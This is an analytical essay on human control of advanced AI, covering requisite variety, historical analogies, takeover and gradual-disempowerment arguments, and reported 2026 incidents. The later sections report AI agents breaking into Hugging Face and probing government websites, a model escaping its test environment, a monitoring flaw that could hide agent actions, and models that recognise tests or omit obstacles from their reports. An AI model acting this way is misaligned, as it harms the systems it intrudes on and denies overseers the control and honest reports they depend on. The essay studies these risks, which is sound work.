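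- **Requisite variety.** They need a wide enough range of responses to deal with whatever disturbs their plans. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter may fail in a blizzard.
- **Goals that fit.** The people and machines they rely on must have compatible goals, at least where their work overlaps. A driver needn't care whether the company gains customers, but he must want to deliver the parcels.

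The term "requisite variety" comes from the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who published his law about it in 1956. In its simplest form, the law is that if there are D kinds of disturbance and each needs a different response, someone with R responses can't reduce the number of different outcomes below D/R. Suppose 12 faults can stop a machine and each needs its own repair. A technician who knows three repairs will get at least four different outcomes, and only one of them is a working machine.

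The law doesn't necessarily rule out control over a cleverer opponent who can keep inventing new faults, because it counts only disturbances that need different responses. Cutting the power deals with every kind of misbehaviour at once, provided the system can't prevent it and has no copies elsewhere. People can also reduce the number of possible disturbances. For example, an AI system that can read a database but not change it can't corrupt the records, however clever it is.

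People who cut the power to an AI system lose whatever it was doing for them. Chin and colleagues distinguish what somebody could do from what they will do, and only the latter counts towards requisite variety. A government might have the legal authority to shut down every data centre but never use it, because hospitals and banks would stop working.

### How AI strains each requirement

Speed mainly makes it harder for people to oversee AI systems. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem wrote about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. Someone reading 450 words a minute as a full-time job would need about 1,800 years to read them all. OpenAI didn't need anyone to do this, because the proof checker Lean could verify the finished proof. Where no such check exists, people must either slow the agents down or have other AI systems monitor them, and the goals of those systems must also be compatible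 with human goals.

Large numbers of AI systems strain people's ability to respond. Suppose a journal receives 80 papers a week and its editors can assess 100. If AI doubles submissions to 160, the backlog grows by 60 papers a week, or more than 3,000 a year, even though no single paper is hard to assess. The editors could use AI to screen submissions, but they would then depend on its judgement about which papers a human should read.

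Superior skill threatens human control mainly through goals. A persuasive system can change what people want, so that they keep achieving their goals but no longer choose them independently. Skill also makes it harder to tell whether a system's goals match people's. Ashby and Roger Conant argued in 1970 that a good regulator needs a model of whatever it regulates, and people may have no adequate model of a system whose reasoning they can't follow.

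Strict rules don't solve this, because a system that must follow detailed instructions can't make full use of its greater skill. Chin and colleagues describe a trade-off between giving a subordinate more freedom to deal with problems and keeping its goals aligned. Companies face this trade-off with expert staff. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci uses the term "control paradox" for the idea that people must sometimes give up control over details to gain control over results. Giving up that control works only if people can still recognise a good result.

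### Gorillas, voters, armies, managers and child heirs

In the best-known argument that control goes to the more capable party, the computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that gorillas' future now depends on people because people are more intelligent. Just over a thousand mountain gorillas survive, largely thanks to human protection. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or field mice.

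But gorillas never had any control over people. They didn't train early humans, own what humans needed or test each human before release, whereas people do all of this with AI. The example therefore shows what can happen to a less capable party with no control over the more capable one, but it is weaker evidence about a party that starts with control, unless that party later loses it.

Voters know far less about inflation than central bankers do, and far less about epidemics than epidemiologists do. They stay in charge partly because they can judge many results without understanding the methods, and partly because experts criticise each other in public. Chin and colleagues treat elections, and ways of removing leaders between elections, as part of a democracy's requisite variety.

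AI could weaken both safeguards. Experts' criticism helps voters only if the experts make different mistakes, and copies of one model may all give the same bad advice. Elections may also be too slow. If AI time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, AI that could do an hour's work at one election could do about five years' work by the next, four years later. Voters could still rely on regulators and courts between elections, but these would also have to keep up with AI's progress.

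Nearly every army could overpower the government it serves. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne have counted nearly 500 attempted coups since 1950, about half of them successful. Still, most countries go through most years without an attempt. Soldiers depend on the state for their pay, many believe in civilian rule, and a coup fails if too many of them refuse to take part. In Moscow in August 1991, elite troops balked at storming the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

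AI systems with the same weights might be able to act together much more easily than thousands of soldiers can. They might also refuse orders together, which would make a coup harder. A perfectly obedient AI army would keep control in human hands, but that control might belong to a single ruler, who could seize more power without needing soldiers willing to help.

Company owners usually know much less about the business than the managers they employ, so they rely on auditors, boards, courts and pay that rises with profits to control those managers. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated in 2023 that about a tenth of large American public companies commit securities fraud in any given year, and that only about a third of corporate fraud comes to light. They put the cost at 1.6% of the companies' value a year, so owners keep most of what they own even though most fraud goes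 undetected.

That is encouraging, because it suggests control doesn't require perfect monitoring. But auditors are about as clever as the managers they check, and managers want money and fear prison. It is unclear what an AI system would fear in the same way. A flawed model could also do more damage than a dishonest manager, because it might be running thousands of companies at once rather than one.

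Cotra compared humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The candidates include honest people, flatterers who will do whatever pleases the child, and schemers who want the company for themselves. The child can't tell them apart in an interview, because they all know what the child hopes to hear.

Child kings also had to stay in control of more capable adults. Louis XIV of France was four when he inherited the throne in 1643. His mother and Cardinal Mazarin governed for him, and Louis took over when Mazarin died in 1661. Edward V of England was 12 when he became king in 1483. His uncle Richard, who was supposed to protect him, took the throne within three months, and Edward disappeared. Mazarin had no claim to the French throne and owed his position to the royal family, while Richard could become king himself. Louis also needed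 protection only until he grew up, an advantage that humanity lacks with AI.

The more capable party is therefore not always in control. But in every case where the weaker party stays in charge, both sides are human. They think at about the same speed, need the same food and live under the same laws, and the gap in skill between them is small compared with the gap between people and gorillas. These cases are good evidence that people can direct somewhat more capable AI systems, especially while people have leverage, but much weaker evidence that people could direct a superintelligence.

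### Hinton's mother and baby

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton said a baby and its mother were the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. A mother responds to her baby because she cares about it, and evolution has made its crying hard for her to ignore. He proposed giving AI systems something like maternal instincts, so that they would protect people even after becoming much more intelligent. He admitted he didn't know how to do this.

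The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with this framing and wanted AI that preserves human dignity and agency. A baby is not in control under Chin and colleagues' definition, even if it gets milk and comfort, because its parents decide where it lives and overrule it whenever they think they know better. If Hinton's plan worked, people might likewise be safe and comfortable without being in control.

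That would still be far better than extinction, and an AI that cared about people might also care about their wish to decide things for themselves. Parents usually let children make more decisions as they grow up, but a caring AI would have to keep letting people decide even as they fell further behind it in ability, which is more like looking after an ageing parent than a child.

The technical obstacle is that developers can reward caring behaviour but can't directly observe whether a system cares, so the flatterers in Cotra's example would also do well in such training. Even a developer who succeeded in building a caring system would face the selection pressure from less caring rivals.

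### Takeover

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes two ways that people who expect humanity to lose control think it could happen. In a takeover, an AI system that had seemed cooperative suddenly seizes power. In gradual disempowerment, people hand over economic, political and social functions to AI until little is left for them to decide.

The fullest argument that AI would take over comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that AI won't stop at human ability, that a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals persistently, and that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones. It also argues that building such a system would be lethal, but that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still prevent the catastrophe.

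MIRI cites Go to support the claim that ability won't level off. Within about a year, programs went from never winning a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. This is good evidence that nothing special happens at the human level, though programs can practise Go millions of times.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, explain the claim about wrong goals in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding its behaviour rather than writing goals into it. Several different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training but very different behaviour later. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food. People ended up liking sweetness so much that they invented sweeteners with almost no energy.

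Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system with the wrong goals would gain by acquiring resources and removing anyone who could interfere. It would also gain by behaving well until it was confident of winning, so people would get no useful warning. They accept that they can't say how it would win. They compare this to playing against the chess program Stockfish, where anyone can predict the result without being able to predict the program's moves. Losing would be permanent, so nobody could learn from the mistake and try again.

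Much of the disagreement is about AI systems' goals. Critics argue that developers train and correct models many times before release, and that models trained on human writing learn what people mean by good behaviour. Evolution involved no comparable check on whether animals understood the purpose of eating. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that knowing what people want is different from wanting it, and that good behaviour in tests doesn't show whether a model wants it.

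Recent models have made that last point more pressing. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested. This makes good test results less reassuring, even for people who reject the rest of MIRI's argument, though it doesn't prove that the model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it.

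The chess comparison is less convincing because chess players start with equal pieces. Stockfish would lose to a competent club player if it had only a king and pawns against a full set. So it matters how much power an AI system starts with and how easily it can get more.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control without any AI system seizing it. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to do what people want. Changes in one area also make it harder to resist changes in another. For example, companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying for laws that favour automation, and AI-generated media can make those laws seem normal.

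Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that this could happen even if every AI system did what its users intended. The competition Hendrycks described could lead companies to make individually sensible decisions that leave everyone with less influence. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, add that people who leave their thinking to AI may lose the ability to do it themselves, a loss the paper calls enfeeblement.

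Small steps can add up to a large loss of control. If people handed over a tenth of their remaining decisions every year, they would make 90% of today's decisions after one year but only 12% after twenty. The change might not seem serious enough to stop in any single year.

Loyal AI systems could help people keep their influence by providing early warnings, better arguments and drafts of new laws. But this wouldn't remove the conflict between what benefits each company and what benefits people as a whole, because companies and lobbyists would use their own loyal systems to advance their own interests. People would need to use their systems together, through governments that still responded to them.

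Another objection is that people sometimes reverse such changes. Chin and colleagues mention the Dutch authorities' use of software that wrongly flagged benefit claimants for fraud. Families spent years unable to clear their names, and in that sense had lost control. But journalists, members of parliament and courts eventually exposed the scandal, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. The country could correct its mistake, though too late for many of the families. Correction would be harder if the journalists, officials and judges had also come to depend on AI.

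Takeover and gradual disempowerment call for different precautions. Testing AI systems for scheming won't stop a country from handing its decisions to honest ones, and protecting human jobs and votes does little against a system that can seize power. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure how much influence people still have, as well as how AI systems behave.

### AI as a normal technology

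The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the claims that superintelligence is near and that greater capability leads to control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that capability is different from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, and that people decide how much power to give an AI system. A brilliant system without money, network access or authority over anyone can't do much, and most organisations will want to see it do small jobs well before giving it important ones.

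Narayanan and Kapoor list limits on power that engineers already apply to other dangerous technology, including restricted permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. They expect controlling AI to become a large part of human work. They also argue that people have always extended their abilities through technology, so AI should be compared with people who use AI. Amadori and colleagues place such views under the "replacement doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to take over many human tasks without overturning the economic and political order.

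Narayanan and Kapoor also made testable predictions. They doubted that AI would do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, Claude was about three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give away part of a bonus. This result counts against the prediction about persuasion but doesn't refute it, because giving away a few pence to help children is only mildly against one's interests. In Kapoor's own experiments, agents chose poor research directions, which fits his and Narayanan's view better.

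Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power explains why generals obey ministers. But it doesn't settle who decides how much power AI systems get, or whether those people can resist competitive pressure. Hendrycks and Kulveit think companies will keep giving AI systems more power because their rivals do. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that companies also lose money when unreliable systems cause damage. The risk of such losses restrains a company only if someone notices the damage and makes the company pay for it.

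The distinction also assumes that AI systems use only the power people give them. In 2026 some took more.

### The incidents of 2026

The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its technical report. In a week, a single agent writing 100 tokens a second can produce about 45 million words, enough to fill several hundred books.

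Other discoveries took longer. The Associated Press reported in late September that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites during the summer. By 23 October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had been reviewing its models' past activity since the Hugging Face break-in. The review shows that people could still find out what the agents had done, but had not noticed much of it at the time.

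In Chin and colleagues' terms, OpenAI's loop was slow at sensing, and outside reviewers found the same kind of weakness. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, discovered several flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since repaired the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

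These incidents may not show that capability is power, because the agents exploited ordinary mistakes and better-designed limits might have stopped them. But the people who made those mistakes work for one of the most experienced AI companies in the world and knew they were testing dangerous abilities. Less careful organisations will probably do worse.

### What stopping achieved

People also showed that they could act on what they found. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In September a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says that the company had teams of agents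 look for ways out of its restricted environments during the pause. They found some, OpenAI closed them, and training resumed on 1 October.

OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, reported on 29 September that the model had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. These decisions are evidence that a leading company can stop despite competition, since OpenAI gave up training time and a planned release while its rivals continued to work.

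Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra also fell short in "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done". Yet Infobae reports that when GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller version describe their work, they more often leave out obstacles they met. In early tests, they were also easier to persuade to break their rules than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI adjusted the models' limits and is investigating the omissions.

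GPT-6.2 Astra is the first publicly released OpenAI model to reach the company's "High" level for helping to improve AI systems. Before using it more widely inside the company, OpenAI built Control Room, a central system that makes it easier to monitor what its models are doing and to stop them. Control Room would be less useful if models learned to recognise when it was monitoring them, or if people became reluctant to stop work they depended on.

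OpenAI made most of these decisions itself, including when to pause and when its repairs were good enough. It announced the resumption of training about three weeks after it happened. The pauses therefore show that a company could control its models, but they are weaker evidence that the public could control the company.

None of this shows that people could stop a far stronger system. OpenAI was stopping models that ran on its own computers and depended on it for everything. It also lost little, since the September pause lasted 11 days and the product was delayed by about two months. A more capable system might anticipate a pause, hide its behaviour until it had copies elsewhere, or persuade people that stopping it was unnecessary. The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence that people can stay in control, because current systems probably couldn't have caused one.

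The incidents don't show that stronger systems will resist, either. Breaking out of a test is different from planning to take over, and people used what they learned to improve their defences. People most need evidence about how systems behave when they could win, but they can't safely collect it.

### Stopping while others race

A pause is also harder to sustain if a rival uses the time to get ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the usual argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Each side gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

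They object that these numbers leave out much of the danger. Losing control of AI would harm the winner of the race as well as the loser. To see how this could change the game, suppose that every country that races adds an expected loss of 1.5 points for both sides:

| Payoff to one country | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back, ignoring the risk | 3 | 0 |
| Race, ignoring the risk | 4 | 2 |
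| Hold back, counting the risk | 3 | −1.5 |
| Race, counting the risk | 2.5 | −1 |

Once the country counts the risk, it should race only if it expects its rival to race. If the added loss were more than 2 points, it should hold back whatever the rival does, and if it were less than 1, it should still always race. The numbers are illustrative, but they help explain why people who disagree about the danger of AI also disagree about whether anyone should stop racing.

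Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so the United States could do more harm by starting a race than by losing a little time. Wang, in NDTV (2026), similarly criticises the industry's "lazy thinking" in treating the arrival of superintelligence as a given. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both said it would make sense to pace development. It also notes that GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while OpenAI was raising money. For countries in the middle range of the table, a promise to hold back is worth keeping only if each can check that the other is keeping it.
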